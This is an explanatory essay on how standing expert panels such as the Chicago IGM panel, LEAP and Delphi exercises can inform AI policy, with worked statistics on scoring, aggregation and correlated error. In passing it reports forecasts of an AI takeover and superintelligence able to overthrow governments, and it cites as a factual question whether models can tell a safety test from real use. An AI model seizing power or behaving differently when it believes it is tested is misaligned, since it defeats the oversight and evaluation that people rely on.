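# Standing Expert Panels as a Guide to AI Policy

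## What a standing expert panel is and how its answers can be checked

A standing expert panel is a fixed group of specialists whom an institution consults repeatedly about policy. The members may answer set questions, write a joint review of the research, or estimate the probability of future events. Economists and climate scientists have worked in such panels for years, and several panels on artificial intelligence now exist. Because the membership stays roughly constant, an outsider can compare the members' answers from last year with their answers today and with what happened in between.

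Governments want advice of this kind on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because they have to make decisions before the evidence is settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

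Experts disagree publicly and widely, so asking one of them does not settle the matter. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In the same week Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who also regard AI as a transformative technology, argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' capabilities.

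The gap is just as wide on dates. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of forecasts, had asked its members in April and May when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals across all mainly non-physical occupations at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert chose 2050, assuming that this happens before 2100.

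Some of this disagreement comes from people predicting different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right. But the study also found that much disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The answer an official gets from a single adviser therefore depends largely on which adviser they pick.

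### Four designs

A panel gathers many such judgements in an orderly way. Existing panels follow four main designs.

| Design | What members do | What comes out | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polled panel | Answer set questions separately | A published tally of the answers | Typically every few weeks |
| Assessment panel | Review the literature and agree on a text | A long report with a summary | Every year to every several years |
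| Delphi panel | Answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, then answer again | A final spread of answers, with reasons | Two or more rounds on each topic |
| Forecasting panel | Put probabilities or dates on future events | Medians and spreads, and scores once the events are decided | Monthly, in LEAP's case |

The best-known polled panel is the US Economic Experts Panel at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, also called the IGM panel. The leading assessment panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the United Nations now has one for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. LEAP is a forecasting panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project.

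The *International AI Safety Report* shows how much work an assessment takes. A team of more than 30 people drafts the text, and outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil-society groups, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers keep full discretion over the content. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, which is quick for an assessment but slow given how fast AI changes.

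Each design has drawbacks. A tally shows exactly how a panel splits but little of the reasoning. An agreed report sets out the evidence at length, but its cautious wording tends to obscure the split. A Delphi exercise collects reasons but takes up the members' time over several rounds. Forecasts are the easiest answers to check, if someone can turn the policy question into an event with a date. Institutions can also combine designs. Bengio and colleagues drew on new work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, to give more specific scenarios and forecasts in their second edition.

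### Open letters

An open letter also puts expert names behind a view, but unlike a panel's members, its signatories select themselves. Newspapers still often treat such letters as a measure of expert opinion. On 13 July 2026 four economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, published a three-point statement on AI and the economy. The organisers' announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later there were nearly 2,000, according to Axios (2026).

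The signatories declared that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, that this "could" transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did, and that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to steer it. Supporters ranged from Paul Krugman to Niall Ferguson, and Axios attributed this breadth to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague". The news site Silicon Canals pointed out that the text contains no employment forecast and no timetable. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described it as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions.

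The letter has two thousand signatures, but nobody knows how many economists read it and declined to sign, or what they would have written instead. A poll can show both. About a month earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* surveyed 16 leading economists on AI and jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which cites the newsletter Platformer. Eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. The sample is small, but it shows a disagreement that the letter could not. All 16 could have signed the letter without contradicting themselves, because it commits signatories only to the possibility of large-scale displacement.

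Self-selection also does nothing to limit how many signatories have a stake in the outcome. Silicon Canals lists OpenAI's chief financial officer, Google's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic among those who signed in their own names, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time. Working close to the technology may make them better informed, but it also gives them a stake in how governments respond. A panel's convenor can decide in advance how many such people to include, while the organisers of a letter mostly accept whoever signs.

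### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a panel reliable may mean that its members give the same answer when asked again, that they agree with one another, that the probabilities they give match how often events happen, or that they are right. A panel can have any one of these properties without the others.

Consistency is the most modest of them, and experts often lack it. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, build on the established finding that experts judge the same case differently when they see it twice. They studied diagnosticians who had rated the same mammograms, or the same images of the lower spine, twice. Because the images stayed the same, any change in a diagnostician's rating was noise in their judgment.

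The test is harder to run on AI policy because members may learn something between rounds that changes their answers. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first wave, nine months earlier, about how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale of technological importance. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. But one point is a large difference on this scale, equal to the distance from credit cards to electricity. To separate noise from learning, a panel would have to repeat some questions after days or weeks, before much news could arrive.

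Agreement among members is what officials and journalists notice first about a panel, and it is the property most easily mistaken for accuracy. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of 14 advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions (0.3 multiplied by itself 14 times). The simulation then makes each adviser's performance depend partly on a factor common to all, though each is still right 70% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2 in the underlying scores, all 14 are wrong together about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. The simulated advisers stand for AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for people, and a reader can't tell from 14 matching answers alone whether the panel's members err independently.

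Checking an answer's accuracy requires an outcome to compare it with. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one member gives an event a probability of 0.2, another gives it 0.6, and it happens. Their scores are (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it had not happened, their scores would have been 0.04 and 0.36. A useful benchmark is 0.25, the score of someone who answers 0.5 to every question.

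Because the errors are squared, members get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A member who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.24 from stating 0.6. Stating 0.8 to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.28, and stating certainty worsens it to 0.40. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so one score proves very little, and only an average over many questions can distinguish skill from luck.

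Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated member gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Calibration is valuable in an adviser, but it is not enough. Suppose five of ten events happen. A member who answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated but gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, and doesn't help the official decide which five to prepare for. A colleague who gives 0.9 to the five that happen and 0.1 to the rest is slightly miscalibrated, because those forecasts are too cautious, but scores 0.01.

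Checking a panel's forecasts depends on asking questions that resolve within a useful time. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, and Sarma and colleagues stress that even experts who know AI systems well have no track record in predicting AGI. A panel can build a track record on shorter-term questions, but how far that skill carries over to long-term ones is a matter of judgement.

### Why an average can beat its members

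The case for consulting many people rests on a piece of algebra. For any set of numerical estimates,

(mean − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − variance of the estimates.

Here the variance is the average squared difference between the estimates and their mean. The equation holds because each member's error is the sum of two differences, one between the member's estimate and the group mean and one between the group mean and the truth. When we square that sum and average over the members, the cross term is zero because differences from a mean add up to zero.

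If three members estimate 10, 20 and 60 for a quantity whose true value is 40, their mean is 30, which has a squared error of 100. The members' own squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 566.7. Subtracting the variance of the estimates, 466.7, gives the mean's squared error of 100. In this case the mean is closer to the true value than any member's estimate, because the errors of the low estimates and the high one partly cancel. The identity also holds for Brier scores. The mean of the two probabilities above, 0.2 and 0.6, is 0.4, which scores 0.36, while the two members' scores average 0.40.

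Since a variance cannot be negative, the mean is never worse than the average member on this measure, but it can easily be worse than the best member. If the estimates had been 10, 20 and 30, all of them would have been too low, so little of the error would have cancelled out. The mean of 20 would have had a squared error of 400, while the member who said 30 would have had a squared error of only 100.

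The identity also explains why a consensus reached by talking deserves some suspicion. Suppose that the first three members confer and all settle on 30. Each is now closer to the truth, but the panel's average has not moved, and an outsider sees unanimity where there used to be a wide spread. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that social influence tends to make estimates converge without making them more accurate.

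### Correlated error and the effective number of experts

Errors cancel only to the extent that they differ. If members have read the same papers and trust the same benchmarks, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging does nothing about that. Suppose that all members are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have correlation r. A panel of n members is then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

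independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies this formula to language models that act as judges, but it comes from the statistics of sampling and holds for any correlated estimates. Forty members at r = 0.3 are worth 40 / 12.7, or about three.

| Members | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

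However large the panel grows, its worth never exceeds 1/r, because the squared error of the average has two parts. The part that comes from members' individual errors shrinks as the panel grows. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the part that comes from shared error as a constant that more experts do not reduce. When the members are alike, *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit even for a method that accounts for the correlation when combining their probabilities.

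So composition matters more than size. At r = 0.3, expanding a panel from 40 people to 400 gains almost nothing, and ten people at r = 0.1 give a more accurate average than those 400. Replacing an expert with someone less accurate can even help. If two experts' errors each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8, the error of their average has a variance of 0.9. Replacing one of them with a person whose errors have a variance of 1.5 but are uncorrelated with the other expert's lowers that figure to about 0.63. However, someone who knows nothing about the subject adds mostly noise.

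For AI, the obvious sources of shared error are a common employer, common training and the same way of extrapolating from the same trends. Sarma and colleagues judge that current forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and they would bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex systems researchers to challenge shared assumptions. It is hard to know how much this would lower r, because measuring r requires a set of questions with known answers, and the long-range questions about AI don't have known answers. The 0.3 used here is only an illustration.

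### Fact, forecast and value

None of these checks works on every kind of question. A question of fact, such as whether current models can tell a safety test from real use, has an answer now, even if it is hard to find. The answer to a forecasting question becomes known later. A question of value, such as how much economic growth a country should give up for a given reduction in risk, has no answer against which to score a panel.

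Policy questions usually combine several kinds of question, and experts who seem to disagree about AI may disagree about only one of them. Axios, for example, quotes the economist John Cochrane's attack on the July statement. Cochrane granted the predictions ("AI might have big effects. It could have risks.") but objected to the demand that policymakers act "before they have any idea what they're doing". A simple count of supporters and opponents would include him as an opponent, but his disagreement is about what governments should do under uncertainty and how competently they would do it. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still choose differently because they weigh security against innovation differently. They argue that decision-makers need experts to make clear whether a disagreement concerns facts, theoretical models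 or values.

A panel can provide that clarity by splitting a policy question into parts before putting it to its members. For example, the question of whether a government should license the training of the largest models has three parts. The first is what today's models already enable an attacker to do. The second is how much a licence would lower the chance of a serious attack by 2030. This requires two forecasts, one with the licence and one without, and only the forecast whose condition comes about can later be checked. The third is whether that reduction is worth the delay to useful products. Members will have views on this too, and a panel may fairly publish them, but expertise in machine learning gives them no special authority over how the public should make that trade-off.

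## The record of the Chicago economists' panel

Since September 2011, the IGM panel has asked prominent American economists to respond to statements about economic policy. Its organisers publish every member's answer by name, so outsiders can study it more closely than most standing panels. The Initiative on Global Markets at Chicago Booth started the panel, and the school's Clark Center now runs it alongside a panel of European economists and another of finance specialists. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, the US and European panels together have more than 80 members.

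### How a poll works

The organisers chose the members from the senior faculty of seven leading departments: Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The seven have equal representation by design (Gordon and Dahl, 2013, *Views among Economists*). Within that limit, the organisers looked for a spread of ages, fields, regions and political leanings. The panel started with 41 people and later added ten more as some original members left. Membership changes slowly. Of the 41 economists listed for a poll from about 2023, 35 were still among the 45 listed for a poll in 2026, though three of them now work outside the seven departments.

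Both members and the public can suggest questions. The organisers usually send members a draft in advance so they can object to vague wording or propose something better. Since September 2022 the Center has used only two words to describe the size of an effect. A "substantial" effect is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question. A "measurable" effect has a clear direction, but experts might disagree about whether it is substantial.

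Each member then chooses "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree" or "strongly disagree". Members can also declare no opinion or not reply. Those who answer rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a comment or a link to research. The Center publishes each member's name, university, vote, confidence rating and comment, with a link to that person's past votes. It also publishes two tallies, one that counts all answers equally and one that weights them by confidence.

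### What confidence weighting does to a result

In the weighted tally, an answer's share is the sum of the confidence ratings of the members who gave it, divided by the sum of everyone's ratings. Suppose six members answer as follows.

| Answer | Confidence ratings | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 9, 8 | 2/6 = 33% | 17/30 = 57% |
| Disagree | 4, 4, 3 | 3/6 = 50% | 11/30 = 37% |
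| Uncertain | 2 | 1/6 = 17% | 2/30 = 7% |

Half the members disagree with the statement, but the confidence-weighted tally has a majority in favour because the two members who agree are much more confident than the three who disagree. Weighting changes very little when confidence is about the same on both sides.

The Clark Center's poll *AI and Productivity Growth* comes close to that second case. It lists every vote on whether ten years of AI use would bring "a substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person in America and Western Europe over the following two decades. (Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley commented that this meant 2033 to 2053, so the poll dates from 2023.) Eighteen members agreed, 19 were uncertain, one disagreed and three did not answer. With the 38 answers counted equally, 47% agreed, 50% were uncertain and 3% disagreed. The weighted shares are 46%, 50% and 4%.

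Even so, one member's confidence rating decided which answer came first in the weighted tally. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 and explained, "I am confident that this is uncertain." Richard Thaler of Chicago also answered "uncertain", but with a confidence of 1 and the comment "Seems unlikely but who knows?" Hoxby was sure that the evidence was inconclusive, while Thaler was admitting he had hardly any view, and the formula gave her answer ten times the weight of his. The ratings for "uncertain" total 87 and those for "agree" total 79. If Hoxby had used the scale as Thaler did and entered 1, "agree" would have led by 79 to 78.

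Weighting also gives more influence to the kinds of people who tend to report high confidence. Gordon and Dahl examined 2,612 ratings from the panel's first year or so, which averaged 6.1. Members rated themselves about 0.7 points higher on topics within their own expertise, and about 1.1 points higher when a question had a large research literature than when it had none. An official would want confidence to rise with expertise and available research. But men also rated themselves 0.3 points higher than women did, and people who had worked in Washington rated themselves 0.5 points higher than those who had not. The largest differences were between people who had trained at different universities. Members with MIT doctorates rated themselves 1.3 points higher than those with Berkeley doctorates, and members with Chicago doctorates rated themselves 1.5 points higher than the Berkeley group.

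On an average rating of 6.1, a gap of 1.5 points gives the Chicago graduate about a quarter more weight than an otherwise similar colleague from Berkeley, which is more than twice the advantage from expertise in the topic. Only about 40 people gave ratings, so a few very confident Chicago graduates could account for much of the gap, but they would still pull the weighted tally towards their views.

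Women on the panel were also 8 percentage points more likely than men to answer "uncertain", a response that made up about a quarter of all answers on average. *Confidence Men?* (2021), by Heather Sarsons and Guo Xu, found that women on the same panel reported less confidence than men, mainly on questions outside their own field. If these women are being realistic about the limits of their knowledge, their answers get too little weight in the confidence-weighted tally. That depends on whether more confident members are also more often right, which can't be determined from the ratings alone.

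### How much the economists agree

Gordon and Dahl used the answers to the panel's first 80 questions, up to the end of October 2012, to test two popular views of economics. In one, economists follow the evidence and agree more as it accumulates. In the other, they belong to rival camps, with free-market economists in some departments and supporters of government intervention in others.

Only 6% of the panel's answers to 80 questions went against the consensus, meaning that a member disagreed when the panel leaned towards agreement, or the reverse. On 32 of the questions, nobody did so. This definition is generous because an "uncertain" answer never counts as dissent. One question asked whether the Federal Reserve's new policies in 2011 would raise growth in 2012 by at least one percentage point. Forty-one per cent of members were uncertain, 37% disagreed and 17% strongly disagreed. Since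 nobody agreed, the question counts as consensus. Under a stricter definition, which treats "uncertain" as a separate position, 30% of answers differed from the most common one, so the same data can fairly be reported as either 94% or 70% agreement.

Questions with a large research literature drew 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers and 8 points fewer dissenting ones than questions with no earlier research. The most divisive statement was about whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly stimulate American exports of goods. Members had little research to draw on and split almost evenly between agreement, disagreement and uncertainty. Gordon and Dahl decided which literatures were large, which they describe as a judgement call. The pattern fits their view that evidence produces agreement, but it would also appear if economists had all learned the same answers to old questions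 from the same textbooks.

Gordon and Dahl then looked for camps in several ways. Members differed in how often they dissented or were uncertain by more than chance would explain. But two members from the same department, or with doctorates from the same school, were no more likely to agree than two from different ones. People who had worked in Washington for the same party tended to agree, but those who had worked for opposite parties were no more likely to disagree than any other pair. Using clustering methods, Gordon and Dahl found no large groups, only three or four people with idiosyncratic views. They also examined the questions on which they expected a split between free-market reasoning and concerns about inequality or market failure. If there were camps, some members would consistently have given the free-market answer and others the opposite one, but the answers were consistent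 with every member being equally likely to give the free-market answer. They concluded that the data contain no sign of a conservative–liberal divide.

### The ideological dimension

Three sociologists, Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy, later found such a divide in the same panel. Their paper, *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession* (2016), used more data, because by May 2016 the panel had answered nearly 200 questions and 51 people had served on it. The analysis included the 47 who had answered enough questions.

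They used principal components analysis, which finds the single line along which people's answers to many questions vary together most. Members' disagreements were related, so knowing what someone thinks about school vouchers helps to predict what they think about the bailout of the car industry. Members who favoured the 2009 stimulus also tended to favour the bailouts and a higher minimum wage, and they were more likely to think that Amazon was using its market power to reduce the supply of books. Members at the other end of the line tended to favour school vouchers and to oppose laws against price gouging after storms. The line therefore runs from support for government intervention to support for free markets.

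To check that this was not a coincidence, Van Gunten and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the members. This keeps each question's tally the same but breaks any connection between one person's answers to different questions. None of the 1,000 shuffles produced a line that explained as much as the real one. The researchers also split the data into an earlier and a later set of questions. Among the 31 people who had answered enough of both, positions on the line in the two sets correlated at 0.85, so a member's position reflects something stable about that person.

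Party and department together accounted for 43% of the variation in members' positions on the line. Members who had served in a Republican administration, or who had senior posts at right-leaning think tanks, were nearer the free-market end. Those who taught at Harvard, MIT, Princeton or Berkeley were nearer the interventionist end than those at Chicago, Stanford or Yale. Where members had trained made no clear difference, which suggests that departments hire like-minded people more than graduate schools produce them. Members with more co-authors in common also held closer positions, even after allowing for party, department and field. Economists may choose collaborators who think as they do, or may come to agree with the people they work with.

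The line explains only 10 to 12% of the variation in answers, so most disagreement on the panel has other sources. The finding about Republicans and right-leaning think tanks rests on five people. Many members fall in the middle of the line, and Van Gunten and colleagues reject the description of economists as polarised. They also do not argue that a member's position on the line is mere prejudice. A belief that government intervention is usually inefficient has ideological content, but it may also rest on evidence.

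### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the two methods detect different things. A search for clusters finds groups with a gap between them. If economists were spread evenly from the keenest free-marketeers to the keenest interventionists, it would find no clusters, even though their views differed widely. Gordon and Dahl's results are therefore good evidence against two separate camps but weaker evidence against a gradual spread, which Van Gunten and colleagues found using more questions and a method suited to detecting it.

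The departmental results differ for a similar reason. Gordon and Dahl asked whether two people from the same department agree more than other pairs, which left only a few colleagues to compare in each case. Van Gunten and colleagues combined the seven departments into two blocs. This makes a modest difference easier to detect, but the result depends on how they grouped the departments.

Van Gunten and colleagues also object to the 6% figure because how united a panel looks depends on what its organisers ask. The IGM panel has voted on whether anyone can predict the stock market, whether a return to the gold standard would be a good idea and whether people who refuse vaccines impose costs on others. Van Gunten and colleagues call these "softball" questions because few people doubted that mainstream economists agreed on them. Suppose nobody dissents on such questions and 15% of members dissent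 on contested ones. If 60 questions out of 100 are easy, the overall rate of dissent is 6%. If only 20 are easy, it is 12%, even though the members' opinions are the same.

Something like this may have happened on the real panel. Nobody took the opposite side on 40% of the first 80 questions, but by 2016 the share was 30% across all of the nearly 200 questions asked. The later questions may have been harder, but the panel had also gained new members, any one of whom could have taken the opposite side.

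An official should therefore ignore the panel's overall rate of agreement and look at individual questions. Replacing a few members would not change the result on the gold standard, but a panel with more members from Chicago and Stanford would probably have voted somewhat differently on the minimum wage or the stimulus. The organisers seem to have understood that the balance of members matters. Van Gunten and colleagues found that members who shared a field were further apart politically than members who did not, and they suspect that the organisers took a "Noah's ark" approach, recruiting experts in the same field from opposite political sides.

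Both studies compare panel members with one another, so neither can measure how far the members' errors are correlated. That correlation determines how many independent experts the panel is equivalent to. If all 40 members make the same mistake, none stands out, and the question counts as a case of strong consensus.

### Nobody has scored the answers

Finding such mistakes would require comparing the panel's answers with what happened later. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, despite 15 years of named votes. This is hard mainly because most of the statements are about causes. Anyone can look up how fast the American economy grew in 2012, but not how fast it would have grown if the Federal Reserve had done nothing. In one poll the Clark Center asked whether the British economy would be at least several percentage points smaller in 2030 than if the country had stayed in the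 European Union. In 2030 economists will know the size of the economy, but they will still have to estimate how large it would have been if Britain had stayed.

The answers are also hard to score because a Brier score requires a probability, and members give a verdict and a confidence rating instead. "Agree" with a confidence of 6 does not mean a 60% chance. "Uncertain" could mean anything from 30% to 70%, or that the member has not thought about the question. Even with the Center's definition of "substantial," it is unclear how large a rise in unemployment would prove the members who expected one right.

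A researcher could use the records for a more modest test, of how often members gave the same answer twice, because the organisers asked the panel some old questions again between July and September 2014. Van Gunten and colleagues left these repeats out of their analysis because they were studying a different question.

### What the panels have answered about AI

The Clark Center's polls on AI deal mostly with growth, jobs, markets and regulation. When public debate turned to the risk of human extinction in September 2026, the center's *AI Risks* (2026) acknowledged that risk but focused on financial dangers. Its columnist, Duncan Weldon, was more concerned that shares were overvalued and that AI investment had grown large enough to endanger the wider economy, with the biggest technology companies set to spend around $800 billion that year.

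The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) reports how the US panel voted on statements about AI and work. The first was that AI would cause "a substantial increase" in unemployment in advanced economies within ten years. Almost two-thirds of the panel was uncertain, and more of the rest disagreed than agreed. The second was that AI would reduce what "substantial numbers of high-skilled workers" could earn, and about half agreed. The third was that there would be "substantially greater uncertainty about the likely returns to investment in education", and more than two-thirds agreed.

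Around March 2026 the Finance panel considered a different fear, that AI might work well enough to ruin existing companies. Members voted on whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would "substantially reduce current stock market valuations" for firms with many white-collar employees. The Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that most were uncertain and the rest were mainly sceptical.

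| Panel and date | Statement, shortened | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2026 | AI will substantially raise unemployment | 9% | almost two-thirds | 25% |
| US, 2026 | AI will reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| US, 2026 | AI will make returns to education much less certain | 69% | not given | not given |
| Finance, about March 2026 | An AI boom will cut the value of white-collar firms | 10% | 61% | 29% |
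| US, 2023 | AI will substantially raise income growth | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| US, 2023 | AI will do much more for growth than the internet did | 20% | 69% | 11% |

The table combines "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". The unemployment, Finance and 2023 figures are weighted by confidence, and the 2023 figures come from adding up the individual votes. It is unclear from the Center's column which tally it uses for the other two statements about work.

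Uncertainty is the most striking feature of these results. About a quarter of answers to the panel's first 80 questions were "uncertain", compared with half on AI and growth, even when every vote counted equally. Members' confidence was also lower, averaging about 4.6 on AI and growth compared with 6.1 in the early polls. Gordon and Dahl's findings would lead us to expect this on a subject with little settled research. The economists' response is sensible, but it gives little guidance to an official who has to plan for unemployment. A member who puts the chance of a large rise in unemployment at 20% and one who puts it at 50% might both answer "uncertain", though their estimates would justify quite different amounts of preparation.

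The Clark Center has also asked its American and European panels whether a handful of companies will dominate the AI industry. It has asked the European panel whether the European Union's AI Act will put European technology firms at a disadvantage, and whether AI will create challenges for society that are hard to "anticipate, plan for, and contain". The last statement comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, but it covers disinformation, privacy, crime, warfare, politics and jobs, so a member could agree because of any one of them.

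### What names and reasons add

Only 9% of leading economists expect AI to cause a substantial rise in unemployment, but that figure alone is misleading, because many of the rest expect or fear other harms that the poll's statement did not ask about. In the comments that the Clark Center published with the poll, Erik Hurst of Chicago pointed out that technologies that displace workers have historically reduced labour force participation rather than raised the unemployment rate. People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed. James Stock of Harvard thought the same outcome more likely this time. Kenneth Judd of Stanford expected many workers to suffer "substantial wage loss" and some older ones to retire early. Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley was more confident that inequality would rise than that unemployment would.

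Members who gave the same answer also differed in their reasons. Eric Maskin of Harvard, like Thaler, was "uncertain" about AI and growth in 2023. But Maskin thought AI would most likely raise growth very substantially in the end and was unsure only how soon, while Thaler thought a substantial effect unlikely. The tally does not show this difference. Members with the same beliefs can also give different answers. In a later poll, the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, Darrell Duffie of Stanford explained that he had clicked "agree" despite his uncertainty because higher income was his median scenario. Another member with his beliefs might well have chosen "uncertain".

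The panel publishes its members' names with their votes, so readers can take into account who is dissenting. The one vote against in the 2023 growth poll came from William Nordhaus of Yale, with a confidence of 7. Nordhaus won a Nobel prize for bringing climate change into the analysis of long-run growth, so his doubts about a forecast of long-run growth deserve more attention than readers might give a result of "3% disagree". He left no comment explaining his vote. Most members leave the comment box empty in most polls on AI, so the published reasons come from a minority.

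Published names also let readers follow one person over time. In 2023 Daron Acemoglu of MIT saw no evidence that businesses could use large language models effectively in production. In 2026 he was still uncertain about the effect on high-skilled workers, but described the evidence as scant "outside of coding". An anonymous poll could show that the panel's average had moved, but not whether members had changed their minds or been replaced.

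Because the votes are named, outsiders can combine them with information that the organisers never collected. Van Gunten and colleagues took members' government posts, think-tank affiliations and co-authors from their CVs and matched them to the votes. Without names, they could still have found that the votes fall along a line from intervention to free markets, but they could not have connected it to party or department. Researchers could use the same method to test whether members with consulting income from technology companies are more optimistic about AI. But economists who know that colleagues and reporters will read their answers may choose "uncertain" over an unpopular opinion, and no one can tell from the published votes how often that happens.

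## Experiments on Delphi and group discussion

The Chicago economists vote separately, so a member who knows something important has no chance to tell the others before they answer. A meeting would allow that, but whoever talks most tends to sway the group, whether or not they know the most. The Delphi method is meant to let experts learn from one another without meeting. Researchers have tested it many times, though mostly on questions much easier than those about AI.

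### The bomb estimates

The method comes from RAND, which began as an adviser to the US Air Force. In the early 1950s two of its researchers, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The study stayed secret for about a decade. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described it in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and gave its purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

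According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the experts' answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

No such attack ever took place, so nobody knows whether the final range was right. If the true number was 1,000, the first range included it and the last one did not, so the experts' answers would have become more misleading as they converged. Dalkey (1967) conceded in *Delphi* that where nobody can check the answers, "all we can say is that opinions do converge". He thought one of the most valuable results of the bombing exercise was a by-product, the outline of a model of strategic bombing that came from the experts' explanations. Researchers later worked out the model in detail.

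### How a Delphi exercise works

Dalkey's 1967 paper describes a typical exercise, which runs roughly as follows. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, also describes four questionnaires.

| Round | What members do | What the organisers send back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privately estimate a number, date or probability | The median and the range of the middle half of the answers |
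| 2 | Revise their estimates, and give reasons if they are still outside that range | The new figures and a summary of the reasons |
| 3 | Revise again and offer counter-arguments | The new figures and a summary of the counter-arguments |
| 4 | Give a final estimate | The final median and spread |

Members of a Delphi panel do not know who gave which answer, so a famous or forceful colleague has less influence. The organisers control what members see between rounds, which keeps out the irrelevant talk common in many meetings. They report the group's view as a median, so the exercise can end without anyone having to give in, and some disagreement normally remains.

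The organisers have considerable power in this arrangement because they write the questions, summarise the reasons and decide when to stop. If their summary weakens a dissenter's argument, the other members may never find out. Anonymity also reduces accountability, although a panel could hide its members' names during the rounds and publish them with the votes afterwards.

### The RAND experiments

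*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes experiments RAND ran in 1968 to test Delphi on questions with known answers. Paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. They did not know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. They usually answered 20 questions, saw the median and the middle half of the group's answers, and then answered again.

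Across 220 questions, the second median was closer to the truth than the first on 89, further away on 51 and equally accurate on 80. In each of the 11 groups, at least as many medians improved as got worse. But the improvement was small, and much smaller than the convergence.

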